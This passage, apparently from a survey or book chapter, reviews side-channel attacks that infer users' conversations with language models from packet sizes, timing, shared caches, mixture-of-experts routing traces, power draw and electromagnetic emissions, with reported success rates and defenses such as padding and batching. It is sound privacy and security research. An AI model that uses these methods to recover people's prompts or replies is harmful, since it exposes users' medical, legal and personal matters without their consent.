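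Police targeted one Vietnamese American man whose high electricity use came from medical equipment. Evidence in the case included text messages in which utility officials noted that some heavy users were Asian. A high total is weak evidence of its cause. More detailed readings might have distinguished the man's equipment from grow lights, but clearing him that way would have revealed to police that someone in the house needed medical care.

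Judge Shelleyanne Chang ruled on November 20, 2025, and entered judgment the following January. According to the Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026), the utility had broken a state law that requires it to keep customers' data confidential. Police had requested data for whole zip codes at regular intervals, using a form that the utility had drafted with the claim of an "ongoing investigation" already printed on it. Chang ordered the utility to stop giving police the names, addresses and consumption data of customers by zip code when there was no such investigation.

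Chang rejected the claim that the utility had violated the California constitution, and ruled for the city and its police chief on all claims. The Sacramento residents ended the program without establishing a constitutional right. Naperville's residents had persuaded a court that the readings were a search, but their case did not change how the city collected them. Chang's order does not limit how often Sacramento's meters take readings or how long the utility keeps them, and police with a genuine investigation can still ask for the data.

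## The timing and size of a language model's replies

An encrypted conversation with a language model leaves a record much like a household's electricity readings. Encryption scrambles the words, but anyone watching the connection, such as an internet provider, a government or someone on the same café Wi-Fi, can still see when each packet of data arrives and how large it is.

Ordinary web encryption is not designed to hide the size of a message. An encrypted packet is as long as the original text plus a roughly fixed number of extra bytes. If a service sent each reply in one piece, an observer would learn only how long the whole reply was and how long it took. But a language model writes one token at a time, and most services send each token, or a small group of tokens, as soon as it is ready so that the user can start reading, so one reply can become hundreds of packets. If a service adds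 100 bytes to every token, packets of 104, 107 and 102 bytes contain tokens of four, seven and two characters.

### Four leaks from 2024

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, tried to turn token lengths back into sentences. Lengths alone leave far too many possibilities. In their example, a sentence says that a woman has two things, a noun of four letters and a noun of five. English has at least 880 nouns of the first length and 905 of the second, which gives nearly 800,000 grammatical sentences. The researchers narrowed the choice by training a language model on an assistant's typical replies, which often repeat the same phrases, and by using each recovered sentence as context for the next. They reconstructed 29% of replies and inferred the topic of 55%. (*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) gives these figures as 27% and 53%.)

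Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, used only the arrival times. To save time, a service can have a small model draft several tokens ahead and a large model check them all at once. Text arrives quickly when the large model accepts the draft and more slowly when it rejects part of it, so the speed depends partly on how predictable the text is. On open-source systems, Carlini and Nasr used this to identify the topic, such as medical advice or coding help, with more than 90% precision. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could tell certain messages apart or infer the user's language. The arrival times reflect the computation as well as the words, since they show which passages the small model could predict. However, the large model isn't necessarily uncertain about the passages that the small model fails to predict.

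An observer can estimate the number of tokens in a reply from the total time it takes, even if the reply arrives all at once, because a model takes about the same time over each token. Models split some languages into many more tokens than others, so this estimate can help reveal the reply's language. *Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024) combined the token count with the lengths of the encrypted texts, pooled up to 50 requests from the same user, and identified the language the user was translating into with an average precision above 75%.

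The fourth leak exposes users to other customers instead of eavesdroppers. Services often cache the results of processing the beginning of a text so that they can reuse them when another text begins the same way. If customers share a cache, an unusually fast reply shows that someone has recently sent a text with the same beginning. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *InputSnatch*, tested this on a medical question-answering system. In 62% of cases they recovered the exact disease a user had entered, and in 13.5% they recovered the precise description of symptoms.

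*Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reports that commercial services now limit each cache to one organization, workspace or account. Customers of a reseller that puts many people on one account still share a cache. Other researchers would keep a shared cache and hide the time it saves. *Mirage* (2026) describes a system that delays a cached reply until it looks as slow as an uncached one.

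Sun and Xiao tested several defenses that disguise only the cached reply. The saved time still showed up in the timing of other replies, because every request behind the cached one in the queue moved forward. In one test, a cached text of 1,024 tokens made 16 other requests finish 68 to 69 milliseconds early. Sun and Xiao also prove that the less leakage a provider allows, the less its customers can gain from one another's cached text. With no leakage, the provider can still save computation, but its customers can't get faster answers from sharing.

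An observer can learn from a cache only whether someone sent a particular text, and has to guess the text first. The plaintiffs in *Halkin* wanted similar yes-or-no answers from the NSA.

### Whisper Leak

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out conversations about one topic, the legality of money laundering, without recovering any words. They used a language model to write 100 versions of a question on this topic, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?", and put each version to each of 28 models 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated Quora questions, and added random extra spaces to every question so that caches would not affect the timing.

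The researchers kept only the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted messages in each reply. They trained three kinds of decoder on 80 of the versions and tested them on the other 20, so none of the test wordings had appeared in training.

A decoder of this kind gives every conversation a score, and the observer chooses the score above which a conversation is flagged. Raising this cutoff usually increases precision and lowers recall. McDonald and Bar Or measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect decoder scores 100%, while random guessing would have scored about 46% in this test because nearly half of the conversations were about money laundering.

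McDonald and Bar Or write that the best decoder scored above 98% for 17 of the 28 models. Their results table lists 12 models above 98%, one at exactly 98.0%, and four between 97.1% and 97.8%, so the claim is slightly too strong. For most of these models, nearly all of the accuracy came from packet sizes. With Mistral Large, sizes alone gave a score that rounds to 100%, while timing alone gave at most 64%. The leak also depended on which company ran the model. The score for GPT-4o mini was 98.6% through OpenAI and 93.4% through Microsoft.

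Some models were harder to read. Three of Google's Gemini models scored between 82% and 84%, and two of Amazon's Nova models and Microsoft's Phi-3.5 scored between 71% and 78%. The two older Gemini models sent about 55 tokens at a time, which leaves an observer few packets to compare. But grouping tokens doesn't fully explain the differences. Phi-3.5 and one of the Nova models sent tokens one at a time, while two of Alibaba's Qwen models sent four or five at a time and still scored 99%.

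The test was also easier than recognizing a topic in general. Most of the 100 versions are the same question in different words and call for much the same answer, so a decoder could do well by learning what that answer looks like. McDonald and Bar Or did not separately test whether their decoders would confuse that answer with one about another topic, such as tax evasion. As with the call to the multiple sclerosis hotline, a correct flag would not show why the user was asking.

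### What a flag is worth when the topic is rare

Few real conversations are about money laundering, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to traffic with 10,000 other conversations for every one on the topic. For 17 of the models, the projected precision was 100% at a recall of 5% to 20%. Observers would miss at least four out of five of the target conversations, but every conversation they flagged would be about money laundering.

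That would be remarkable, because false alarms usually far outnumber correct flags when the target is rare, as with the marijuana growers, and this topic is ten times rarer. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is on the topic, and a test catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million conversations, it correctly flags 99 and wrongly flags 9,999, so only about 1% of its flags are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

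The experiment was too small to show that the decoders made so few mistakes. The figures in the paper imply that each test included only about 2,300 unrelated questions, so a projected precision of 100% means that the decoder flagged none of those. One false alarm would have cut the projected precision at 20% recall to about 4.5%. Even when a test had no false alarms, the usual 95% confidence limit allows a false-alarm rate of up to about one in 770, and at that rate only 1.5% of the flags would be right. McDonald and Bar Or recommend interpreting the projections conservatively. Their results show that the decoders rank conversations extremely well, but not that someone could search a whole country's traffic without accusing many innocent people.

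### Ten conversations instead of one

Low recall protects people much less if they keep returning to a subject. If a decoder catches a share *r* of conversations on a topic, the chance that it catches at least one out of *n* is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

With a recall of 20%, the chance of detecting at least one of ten target conversations is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Even with a recall of 5%, the chance is about 40%.

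This calculation assumes that the conversations are independent, meaning that missing one doesn't make the decoder more likely to miss the next. Real conversations probably aren't fully independent, because the same person may always use the same well-protected service or ask in a way that produces unusual replies. In the extreme case, the decoder catches either all ten conversations or none, and the chance stays at 20%.

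False alarms also accumulate. If the decoder wrongly flags 1% of conversations on other topics, someone who has ten such conversations has almost a 10% chance of being flagged at least once. An observer could wait for two flags from the same person, which would cut the chance of a false alarm to about 0.4%. At a recall of 20%, this would still catch about 62% of the people who had ten conversations on the topic, again assuming independence. Greveler's team used the same remedy, requiring two chunks of a film to match. These figures fit the threshold reading of the mosaic theory unusually well, because several flags from one person can be strong evidence even though a single flag may be weak.

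McDonald and Bar Or suggest that watching one user repeatedly would increase confidence, but they did not test this. The closest experiment is in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* by Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), who studied AI agents, language models that carry out tasks using tools such as web search. Their decoder used encrypted traffic to identify which of 50 agents someone was using, with about 87% accuracy. They then inferred people's occupations from the mix of agents each person used over time, since programmers and medical researchers, for example, tend to use different ones.

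For simulated users in jobs with high exposure to language models, the top three guesses from 12 occupational groups included the correct one 74% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. For 49 real people, the figure was 69%, although that test started from their usage preferences. Accuracy rose as the histories included more agents.

### Padding, batching and decoy packets

McDonald and Bar Or also tried three ways of disguising replies from GPT-4o mini. The table shows how each changed a decoder's score.

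| Defense | What it does | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Adds filler of random length to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Token batching | Sends five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Packet injection | Mixes decoy packets in with the real ones | 98.1% | 93.3% |

These drops look small, partly because McDonald and Bar Or chose a model that was unusually hard to protect. Sending five or more tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the other models they tested. Decoy packets cut the score for Grok 3 mini from 90% to 72% when the decoder used only sizes, but did not lower it for Gemini 1.5 Flash. They also typically double or triple the traffic.

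A score of 93% may also pose less risk than it seems to. McDonald and Bar Or judged that random padding probably removed the practical risk from the attacks known at the time. The arithmetic for rare topics supports this judgment, because a slightly less accurate decoder can produce far more false alarms than correct flags. This reasoning applies less to someone an observer already suspects, since the topic is no longer rare among that person's conversations.

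The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. Between August and October, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced fixes, while some others declined or never replied. All 28 models were scored before the fixes, and newer models have since replaced most of them.

### NetEcho's attempt to recover whole conversations

*NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) first examined which defenses services were using. The chatbots that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves both grouped and padded their tokens. The interfaces through which other companies use the same models mostly just grouped them. When another company built its own chatbot on one of those interfaces, it usually sent the text to its users one token at a time, so the leak returned between that company and its users. In a test with ten medical topics, a decoder identified the right topic 73% of the time from GPT-4o's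 own interface and 92% from a chatbot built on top of it.

Padding doesn't hide everything either. DeepSeek's model can predict several tokens at once, and how many arrive together varies with the text. Using only these counts, without size information, the decoder identified 73% of medical topics and 54% of legal ones. With GPT-4o, the same method did no better than chance.

The researchers then built NetEcho, a system that tries to reconstruct the user's prompt and the model's reply. It searches for known conversations with similar traffic, has a language model write a reply that fits the observed packet sizes, and infers a likely prompt from that reply. Across 1,200 conversations, they report recovering about 65% of the replies and 80% of the prompts in medicine, and about 80% of the replies and 55% of the prompts in law.

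These percentages are average similarities between the reconstructed text and the real text, not shares of conversations that NetEcho reconstructed exactly. The researchers counted a reconstruction as a success if it was at least 50% similar, a threshold they took from Weiss and colleagues, and about 95% met it. But a reconstructed diagnosis could easily meet that threshold while naming the wrong disease.

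Some of the similarity was already present in the known conversations that NetEcho first retrieved. The table compares those conversations with NetEcho's final reconstructions, averaging the paper's three measures of similarity over the six setups tested.

| Text | Similarity of the first retrieved examples | Similarity after reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Medical prompts | 80% | 83% |
| Medical replies | 57% | 66% |
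| Legal prompts | 42% | 53% |
| Legal replies | 63% | 83% |

The medical prompts were all highly structured and asked the model to choose a disease from a list, so any two were likely to be similar. NetEcho added only about three percentage points. The legal replies are much better evidence that packet sizes can reveal wording. For legal replies from DeepSeek's own chatbot, the retrieved examples were 42% similar to the originals on a measure that compares texts character by character, and the reconstructions were 90% similar. For GPT-4o's interface, the reconstructions were only 49% similar.

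NetEcho also had an advantage because the kind of conversation was known in advance. *SkillWatermark* (2026) points out that NetEcho relies on the structured vocabulary of fields such as medicine and law, and that padding and batching have made the 2024 token-length method ineffective. The researchers also ran a harder legal test with 100 topics of very uneven frequency, and NetEcho still passed the 50% threshold for 98% of conversations through a chatbot and 88% through GPT-4o's interface. But the test covered only contract clauses, and nobody has shown that NetEcho can recover an ordinary conversation that changes subject.

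### Traffic from teams of agents

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, used a broader set of questions than Whisper Leak. They collected 60,000 conversations by putting 60 prompts to ten models, and sorted the prompts into six categories, including summarization, coding and logical reasoning. Using only the packets in the replies, their decoders chose the right category for unfamiliar prompts 67% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. (The abstract gives 76.7%, which does not match the detailed results.) The decoders most often confused coding and mathematics, probably because both tend to produce long step-by-step answers.

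They also recorded traffic from teams of two to five agents on tasks such as fixing software bugs, analyzing contracts and bargaining. This traffic consisted of the calls each agent made to a language model while the team was still working, so it is better evidence about how a system reaches an answer than traffic that carries a finished reply to a reader.

From one agent's traffic, a decoder identified which of ten types of task the team was doing 66% of the time when the agents all talked to each other and 78% when a central planner coordinated them. With traffic from up to four agents, accuracy rose to between 84% and 86%. Even without any information about sizes, the timing and order of the calls were enough to identify the task 54% to 59% of the time. Padding every packet to the same length would therefore not conceal what such a team was doing.

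Every run belonged to one of the ten known types, which made the decoding easier because the decoders never had to detect that a task was new. Their accuracy also depended on how the team was organized. When Pouryousef and colleagues trained a decoder on one arrangement and tested it on the other, accuracy fell from 83% to 52%.

An employer could use the same methods to find out which AI agents are running on its network. *Detecting Shadow AI*, which is about finding agents that a company has not approved, says that one drawback of traffic analysis is that it works by inferring topics.

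## Which parts of a model were active

An eavesdropper can see only the packets that leave a data center, but the operator can also record which parts of the model were active.

Many of today's language models run each token through only part of the network. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain a set of small subnetworks, called experts, and each token goes to only a few of them, which saves computation. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) found that the top ten models with published designs in a public ranking all worked this way. The word "expert" is a little misleading, since a single expert usually handles many unrelated things.

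OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a fairly small example, gpt-oss-20b, which has 24 layers with 32 experts in each. In every layer, a router scores the experts for the current token and picks the top four. The model has 20.9 billion parameters, the numbers it learned in training, but uses only 3.6 billion of them for each token.

A routing trace lists these choices. For one token in gpt-oss-20b, it contains four expert numbers for each of the 24 layers, such as 3, 11, 19 and 30 for the first. It contains no words and looks like bookkeeping. Tan, Liu and colleagues note in *When Routing Reveals Membership* (2026) that operators may keep routing data for monitoring, debugging, load analysis and safety audits.

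### Recovering text from expert numbers

*Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) showed that routing could expose another user's prompt, though only under strong assumptions. *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) examined how much of an ordinary text someone could recover from the routing trace alone.

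The researchers ran gpt-oss-20b on 100 million tokens of web text, cut into 32-token passages, and recorded which experts it used. They then trained two decoders on the passages paired with these records, and tested them on 10 million held-back tokens. The decoders received the four experts selected in each layer, but not the routers' scores or anything the experts calculated.

The first decoder worked on one token at a time. The second took the traces of all 32 tokens in a passage together.

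| Decoder | First guess correct | Correct token in top five | Correct token in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token at a time | 63.1% | 80.3% | 84.3% |
| 32 tokens together | 91.2% | 94.3% | 94.8% |

In a passage of 32 tokens, the first decoder would get about 12 wrong on average and the second about three.

This gain comes from aggregation. Both decoders used the same kind of record, but the second could compare each token's trace with its neighbors'. That helps in two ways. First, a router responds to context, so the same token leaves different traces in different places. Ye and colleagues found that in another model, a colon took different paths through the experts depending on whether it appeared in Python code, before a list or in a time of day. Neighboring traces can show that the passage is code, which makes the colon easier to recognize. Second, the decoder can use ordinary knowledge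 of language. If a trace fits both "their" and "there", the surrounding words usually show which is right.

Using the neighbors, the second decoder correctly guessed some tokens that the first had not ranked in its top ten. This happened for at least 6.9% of tokens, because the first decoder's top ten missed the correct token 15.7% of the time, while the second decoder's first guess was wrong only 8.8% of the time. The second decoder also had a different design, which may explain some of the improvement. Size alone probably doesn't explain it, because the first decoder got worse when Nuriyev and Kulp gave it more than six layers.

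Knowledge of language helps least with names, numbers and passwords, which are often the most sensitive parts of a text. The web text included some passwords and access keys, but the decoder's average accuracy of 91.2% doesn't show how many of these it recovered.

### Counting the bits

A router that picks four experts out of 32 has

(32 × 31 × 30 × 29) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 35,960

possible choices. One layer's choice can therefore carry at most log₂ 35,960, or about 15.1 bits, and 24 layers can carry at most about 363. The model's vocabulary has 201,088 tokens, so naming one takes at most 17.6 bits.

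No single layer could give every token its own set of experts, because there are far fewer sets than tokens. Two layers together could in principle, and 24 layers have more than enough combinations. In this sense a routing trace is a very pure example of a mosaic, since its pieces could identify an arbitrary token only when combined.

A layer reaches 15.1 bits only if it uses all 35,960 sets equally often, and real layers use some sets more often than others. Nuriyev and Kulp counted how often each set occurred and calculated each layer's entropy, the average information in its choice of set. A layer that nearly always used the same four experts would have an entropy close to zero. The entropies of the 24 layers added up to 206 bits, or about 8.6 per layer.

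Even 206 is an upper bound, because adding the layers' entropies counts a fact about a token twice if two layers reveal it. This overlap was especially heavy among the first seven layers.

Still, 206 bits is almost 12 times the number needed to identify a token. This makes recovery possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the bits might encode something other than the token. If an operator attached a random 206-bit number to every token, the log would carry just as much information but reveal nothing about the text. Or if the routers responded only to a token's position and the subject of the passage, the trace would vary a great deal, but "cat" and "dog" could look identical. For this reason the researchers warn against reading the capacity as "bits of token identity."

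Real routers behave a little like the second example. Ye and colleagues separated the part of a model's internal state that affects the router's choice from the part that can't. In the middle layers of six models, the part that affects routing contained almost no information about which token was present. That information appeared only in the earliest and final layers. In gpt-oss-20b, tokens that took the same path through the middle layers tended to share a meaning, even across languages. One such group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning.

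Some of the 206 bits are therefore about how a word is used in context. They may not help much in telling synonyms apart, but someone who wanted to know what a digital mind was thinking about might well prefer them to the exact word.

### What the invertibility result proves

A model's hidden states are the long lists of numbers it calculates for each token at each layer. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states in standard language models. In principle, the hidden state at the last token is enough to identify the entire prompt.

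"Almost surely" refers to the random parameters that developers give a model before training. For any two prompts, the parameters that make their states coincide form an extremely thin set, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper, and a random point has zero probability of landing exactly on the curve. The proof also shows that ordinary training can't move the parameters into that set. Developers could still create such a coincidence deliberately, for example by giving two tokens identical starting numbers.

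The researchers compared 100,000 prompts with one another, about five billion comparisons, looking for two that produced the same state. They found none in any of the models they tested. They also built a program that recovers the text from the recorded states. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the recorded state, then does the same for the second, much like the attack on the password checker. For ten tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, it needs at most 320,000 attempts. On GPT-2 Small, an old and small model, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, taking an average of 28 seconds each.

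This program needs a copy of the model and the full hidden state at every position. In gpt-oss-20b, the state at each layer consists of 2,880 numbers, but a routing trace records only the names of four experts. The theorem shows that the hidden states contain the text, but it doesn't extend to routing traces because many different states lead to the same four names. The decoding experiment shows how much of the text can be recovered from the traces.

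Nikolaou and colleagues call hidden states "the prompt in disguise" and argue that data protection rules should treat them like the prompt. For a language model, the exact text may also be more useful to an observer than a transcript of someone's speech, because anyone with the text and a copy of the model can rerun the model and inspect nearly everything it calculated. A rerun from a reconstruction that is 91% correct would only approximate the original.

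### Noise and narrow test conditions

To imitate imperfect measurements, Nuriyev and Kulp replaced some of the recorded experts with random ones. Accuracy fell as the noise increased, but recovery remained possible. The overlap between layers probably helps. It reduces the information in the trace, but when one layer's record is wrong, other layers may still contain the same fact.

The test conditions favored the decoder. The passages were short, and the researchers haven't established how well the method works on texts of hundreds or thousands of tokens. The decoder saw all 24 layers, but a real observer might see only a few. The same model produced the training and test traces from the same collection of web text. A decoder trained on one model might fail on another, because expert 7 in one doesn't correspond to expert 7 in the other.

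The traces also came from gpt-oss-20b reading web pages, not writing. But a model runs each token it writes through its experts too, including any reasoning that a service hides from users. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b writes an average of more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per problem on a set of competition mathematics questions. A routing trace of that reasoning might expose steps that the final reply often leaves out, though the experiment did not test this.

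Nuriyev and Kulp advise operators to guard routing traces as carefully as the text. They also suggest making the experts' workloads look alike or renumbering the experts from time to time, but they did not measure how well these defenses work or how much overhead they add.

### Inferring the trace from hardware

The decoding experiment began with a perfect trace. *MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a spy program on the same machine could obtain one without access to the model's records.

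One of their methods works on an ordinary processor while the model is writing a reply. The spy asks the operating system to move a small piece of every expert out of main memory. The model then writes one token, and the experts it uses are brought back in. The spy then times how long each piece takes to load. Pieces that load quickly belong to the experts the model has just used. A related method works on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models.

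The researchers then used a simple decoder to infer words from the list of active experts. The table shows their results for DeepSeek-V2 Lite, which activates six of 64 experts in each of 26 layers.

| Source of the trace | Active experts identified | Reply tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own software | All | 93.6% |
| Memory timing on an ordinary processor | 99.2% | 92.8% |
| Memory timing on a GPU | 94.3% | 82.5% |

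These figures better show the effect of realistic noise. Missing or confusing about 6% of the experts reduced the share of text recovered by 11 percentage points. The GPU method made systematic errors because neighboring experts shared blocks of memory and were easy to confuse. These errors may reduce recovery by more or less than random ones would.

Ding and colleagues decoded each token separately and, with a perfect trace, recovered far more than the 63.1% in the later experiment, so aggregation across tokens is evidently not always necessary. Their task was easier in some respects. The replies in this test used about 40,000 different tokens, the training and test replies came from the same dataset, and each layer of their model has about 75 million possible choices of active parts instead of 35,960. When they trained the decoder on one kind of text, such as medical answers, and tested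 it on another, such as financial ones, it recovered only 68% to 86% of tokens.

Many of the decoder's mistakes kept the meaning, such as "home" for "house", but others changed facts. It turned the Four Seasons Hotel into the "Sixhour Hotel" and the year 1999 into 1989. Someone reading the reconstruction would easily follow the topic but couldn't rely on the names and dates.

The spy also has to share a machine and some software with the victim, and other users' activity makes it less accurate. With three other copies of the model running, the share of experts it identified fell to 81% on the CPU and 68% on the GPU.

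### When only the totals remain

A model processes all the tokens in a prompt at once, so the hardware shows only how many tokens each expert handled, not which ones or in what order.

The total number of tokens each expert processed can still reveal what a prompt was about. On a GPU, the number of parallel tasks each expert ran had a correlation of 0.993 with its share of tokens. Ding and colleagues used these totals to infer which of 116 illnesses a patient's prompt mentioned, and were right 99.8% of the time when the prompt followed a template they knew. With free-form prompts and totals taken directly from the software, they were right 57% to 69% of the time, compared with less than 1% for guessing.

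In *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, Avinash (2026) used totals to sort prompts into coding, mathematics, stories and factual questions with 92.5% accuracy. The study used only 80 prompts and one model, but like the illness results, it suggests that totals are good at revealing topics.

Wording is much harder to recover. *RouteScan* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors use totals to find harmful requests without reading anyone's text. In tests on four models, including gpt-oss-20b, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one at least 91% of the time. When the researchers tried to reconstruct medical prompts from the same data, they got an average word-overlap score of 0.16, where 1 is perfect, and recovered none of the exact names, dates or clinical values. They could still tell better than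 chance whether a prompt was about cancer.

Ruyi Ding worked on both this study and *MoEcho*. The two results are compatible because identifying a topic takes far less information than recovering the wording. But one failed attack is weak evidence that a log is safe, especially since better decoders have already extracted more from routing traces than earlier ones did.

Totals can even help reveal which texts a developer used to fine-tune a model, meaning to train it further for a particular purpose. Tan and colleagues tested this, setting their test to wrongly flag only 1% of other texts. When they combined each expert's average use with the model's ordinary outputs, they identified between 2.7 and 9.4 percentage points more of the fine-tuning texts than with the outputs alone. Adding noise to the log reduced this gain but also made the log less accurate for the operator. In one test, noise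 that cut the gain from 8.4 points to 1.6 lowered the correlation between the noisy log and the true figures to 0.59.

### From busy chips to a routing trace

The spy program in *MoEcho* ran on the same machine as the whole model. Larger models often split each layer's experts among many chips. Every such layer then needs two rounds of communication, one to send the tokens to their experts and one to collect the results (Polyakov, Demouth and Zhou, 2026, *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink*).

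Nuriyev and Kulp point out that an observer might then need to know only which chip was busy at each moment. If every expert had its own chip, a list of busy chips would be a routing trace. If the observer didn't know which expert was on which chip, they could work this out by comparing how often each chip was active with how often the model uses each expert on ordinary text. Codebreakers do the same when they match the most common symbol in a cipher to the letter E. Overseers of computing might want a log of chip activity for quite different reasons, but the log could also reveal text.

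The researchers describe this route but did not test it, and real systems would make it harder. One setup in *Communicate the Change* (2026) spreads a layer's 128 experts across 32 GPUs, with four on each. Knowing which GPU is busy narrows the choice from 128 experts to four, which provides five of the seven bits needed to identify one. Each GPU also serves its own set of requests, so its activity combines work for many users.

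The log would also need frequent readings. In the *MoEcho* tests, DeepSeek-V2 Lite took about 0.09 seconds to write a token, or roughly 3.5 milliseconds for each of its 26 layers. One reading a second would blend all the layers of about 11 tokens. A thousand readings a second would give three or four per layer, which is enough in principle to tell the layers apart, though a system that writes tokens faster would need more frequent readings.

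A log too slow or too crowded to show individual tokens could still contain totals, which depend on what the model is processing. In the 32-GPU setup, the busiest GPU handled about five times the average load with prompts of random tokens, but only 2.2 times with real text.

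## Memory use, power draw and electromagnetic emissions

Only models that divide their work among experts leave routing traces, but every model uses memory and power. Both can vary with the data even when the model performs the same operations in the same order.

Processors store numbers as ones and zeros, and their circuits use extra energy whenever a bit switches from one to the other. Changing a stored 7 to a 6 (0111 to 0110 in binary) switches one bit, while changing it to an 8 (1000) switches all four. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect on an Nvidia A100, a data-center GPU, as it multiplied large tables of numbers. The GPU drew about 239 watts when all the entries in each table were the same and 398 watts, or 67% more, when they were random.

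Those were extreme inputs, and two ordinary sentences would probably differ much less. In *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, Gregersen, Patel and Choukse varied the numbers in subtler ways, such as how similar their bits were. Power changed by nearly 40% at most, according to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026). The running time stayed the same in their main tests, so a timing log alone would not have shown the difference.

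Switching also makes electric currents rise and fall, which produces electromagnetic waves, so an antenna near a chip can pick up some of the same information as a power meter. Memory use, by contrast, varies because a model looks up each token in a large table, where every token has its own row, as Xu, Roy and colleagues (2026) explain in *SLAC*. Anyone who can tell which part of memory the model has just used therefore has a clue to the token.

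### Output words from a small computer's emissions

Some people run a language model on their own device so that their conversations never reach a company's servers. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (October 2026), Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues tested whether the device's emissions could still reveal those conversations. They ran Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small model from Meta, on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. They placed a probe on the underside of the circuit board, at the processor. An observer would need this kind of physical access and a similar device to train a decoder, but no access to the victim's software.

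The researchers concentrated on the model's last step in choosing a token, when it multiplies its final hidden state of 2,048 numbers by a table to score each of the 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary. The emissions during this multiplication vary with the hidden state.

The first decoder tried to identify which of 50 words related to health and privacy the model was writing, and was right 97.2% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. A second decoder estimated the hidden state from the emissions and used it to rank all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary. For the same 50 words, its first choice was right 94.3% of the time. This is less impressive than picking any token from the full vocabulary would be, because the decoder had trained on recordings of exactly these words and may have learned to produce one of 50 familiar states.

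A harder test used 25 words that were absent from the training recordings. The decoder that scored 94.3% on familiar words placed the correct new word in its top 100 only 11.8% of the time. After the researchers changed how they trained it, this rose to 67%, and the correct word's median rank was 54, but the correct word never ranked in the top five. Narrowing 128,256 tokens to 54 provides about 11 of the 17 bits needed to identify one. For the new word "clinic", an intermediate version favored related words such as "doctor" and "patient", so the topic of an unfamiliar word was easier to recover from the emissions than the word itself.

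Hidden states also reflect the prompt, so the researchers trained a third decoder on about 2.6 million prompts and the hidden states they produce. Given hidden states estimated from the emissions, this decoder produced prompts that averaged 0.82 in similarity of meaning to the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Its output included the exact keyword in 88.7% of 1,024 tests.

These figures make prompt recovery look more advanced than it is. Every prompt in this test told the model to say only "hello" and a keyword, so the one sensitive word in the prompt was also a word the model was writing. A question about a symptom would be much harder to recover if the answer didn't repeat the symptom.

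The researchers could estimate an internal state from outside the computer, which may be the more important result. This could matter for a system that works something out without writing it down, but this experiment measured only states that were about to produce a word.

The test conditions also made decoding easier. The researchers fixed the processor's speed, marked the step they wanted with an electrical signal, and made the keyword always the second token of a two-token reply. They did not test a GPU, and they expect decoding to be harder on one because it runs faster and does more work in parallel.

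### Learning the length and learning the content

An observer without physical access to a chip may still be able to share it with other customers. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) studied Nvidia's GH200, which joins a CPU and a GPU and automatically moves frequently used data into the GPU's memory. Operators can divide the GPU into isolated partitions for different customers, but the partitions share the system that moves the data. A program in one partition can time how long its own data takes to move, and the delay depends partly on what programs in the other partitions are doing.

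The researchers used these delays to estimate how many tokens Google's Gemma 3 1B, running in another partition, had processed in the prompt and reply combined. Their average error was 4.6 tokens. They tested only 20 prompts and assumed that the observer knew which model was running and that the model handled one request at a time. The decoder also used signs of the program shutting down to detect the end of each run. Those signs might never appear in a commercial service, which usually keeps its model loaded between requests.

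Nvidia told the researchers that it did not consider this a security issue because the leak is coarse-grained. That seems a fair description of the token counts. If a conversation can be any length up to 1,000 tokens, an observer who knows the length to within about five tokens either way can distinguish roughly 100 lengths. The observer therefore learns less than seven bits, which is not enough to identify one arbitrary token.

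The length of a reply can still reveal whether a model refused a request, because many models refuse in a sentence or two but answer acceptable requests at some length. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) estimated the length of replies from delays in a server's main memory, and used it to infer whether a model had refused (*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*). Their accuracy, averaged equally across refused and accepted requests, was at best 95.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. An observer would learn that a customer had asked for something the model treated as forbidden, but not what it was. The method does not work on models whose refusals are as long as their answers.

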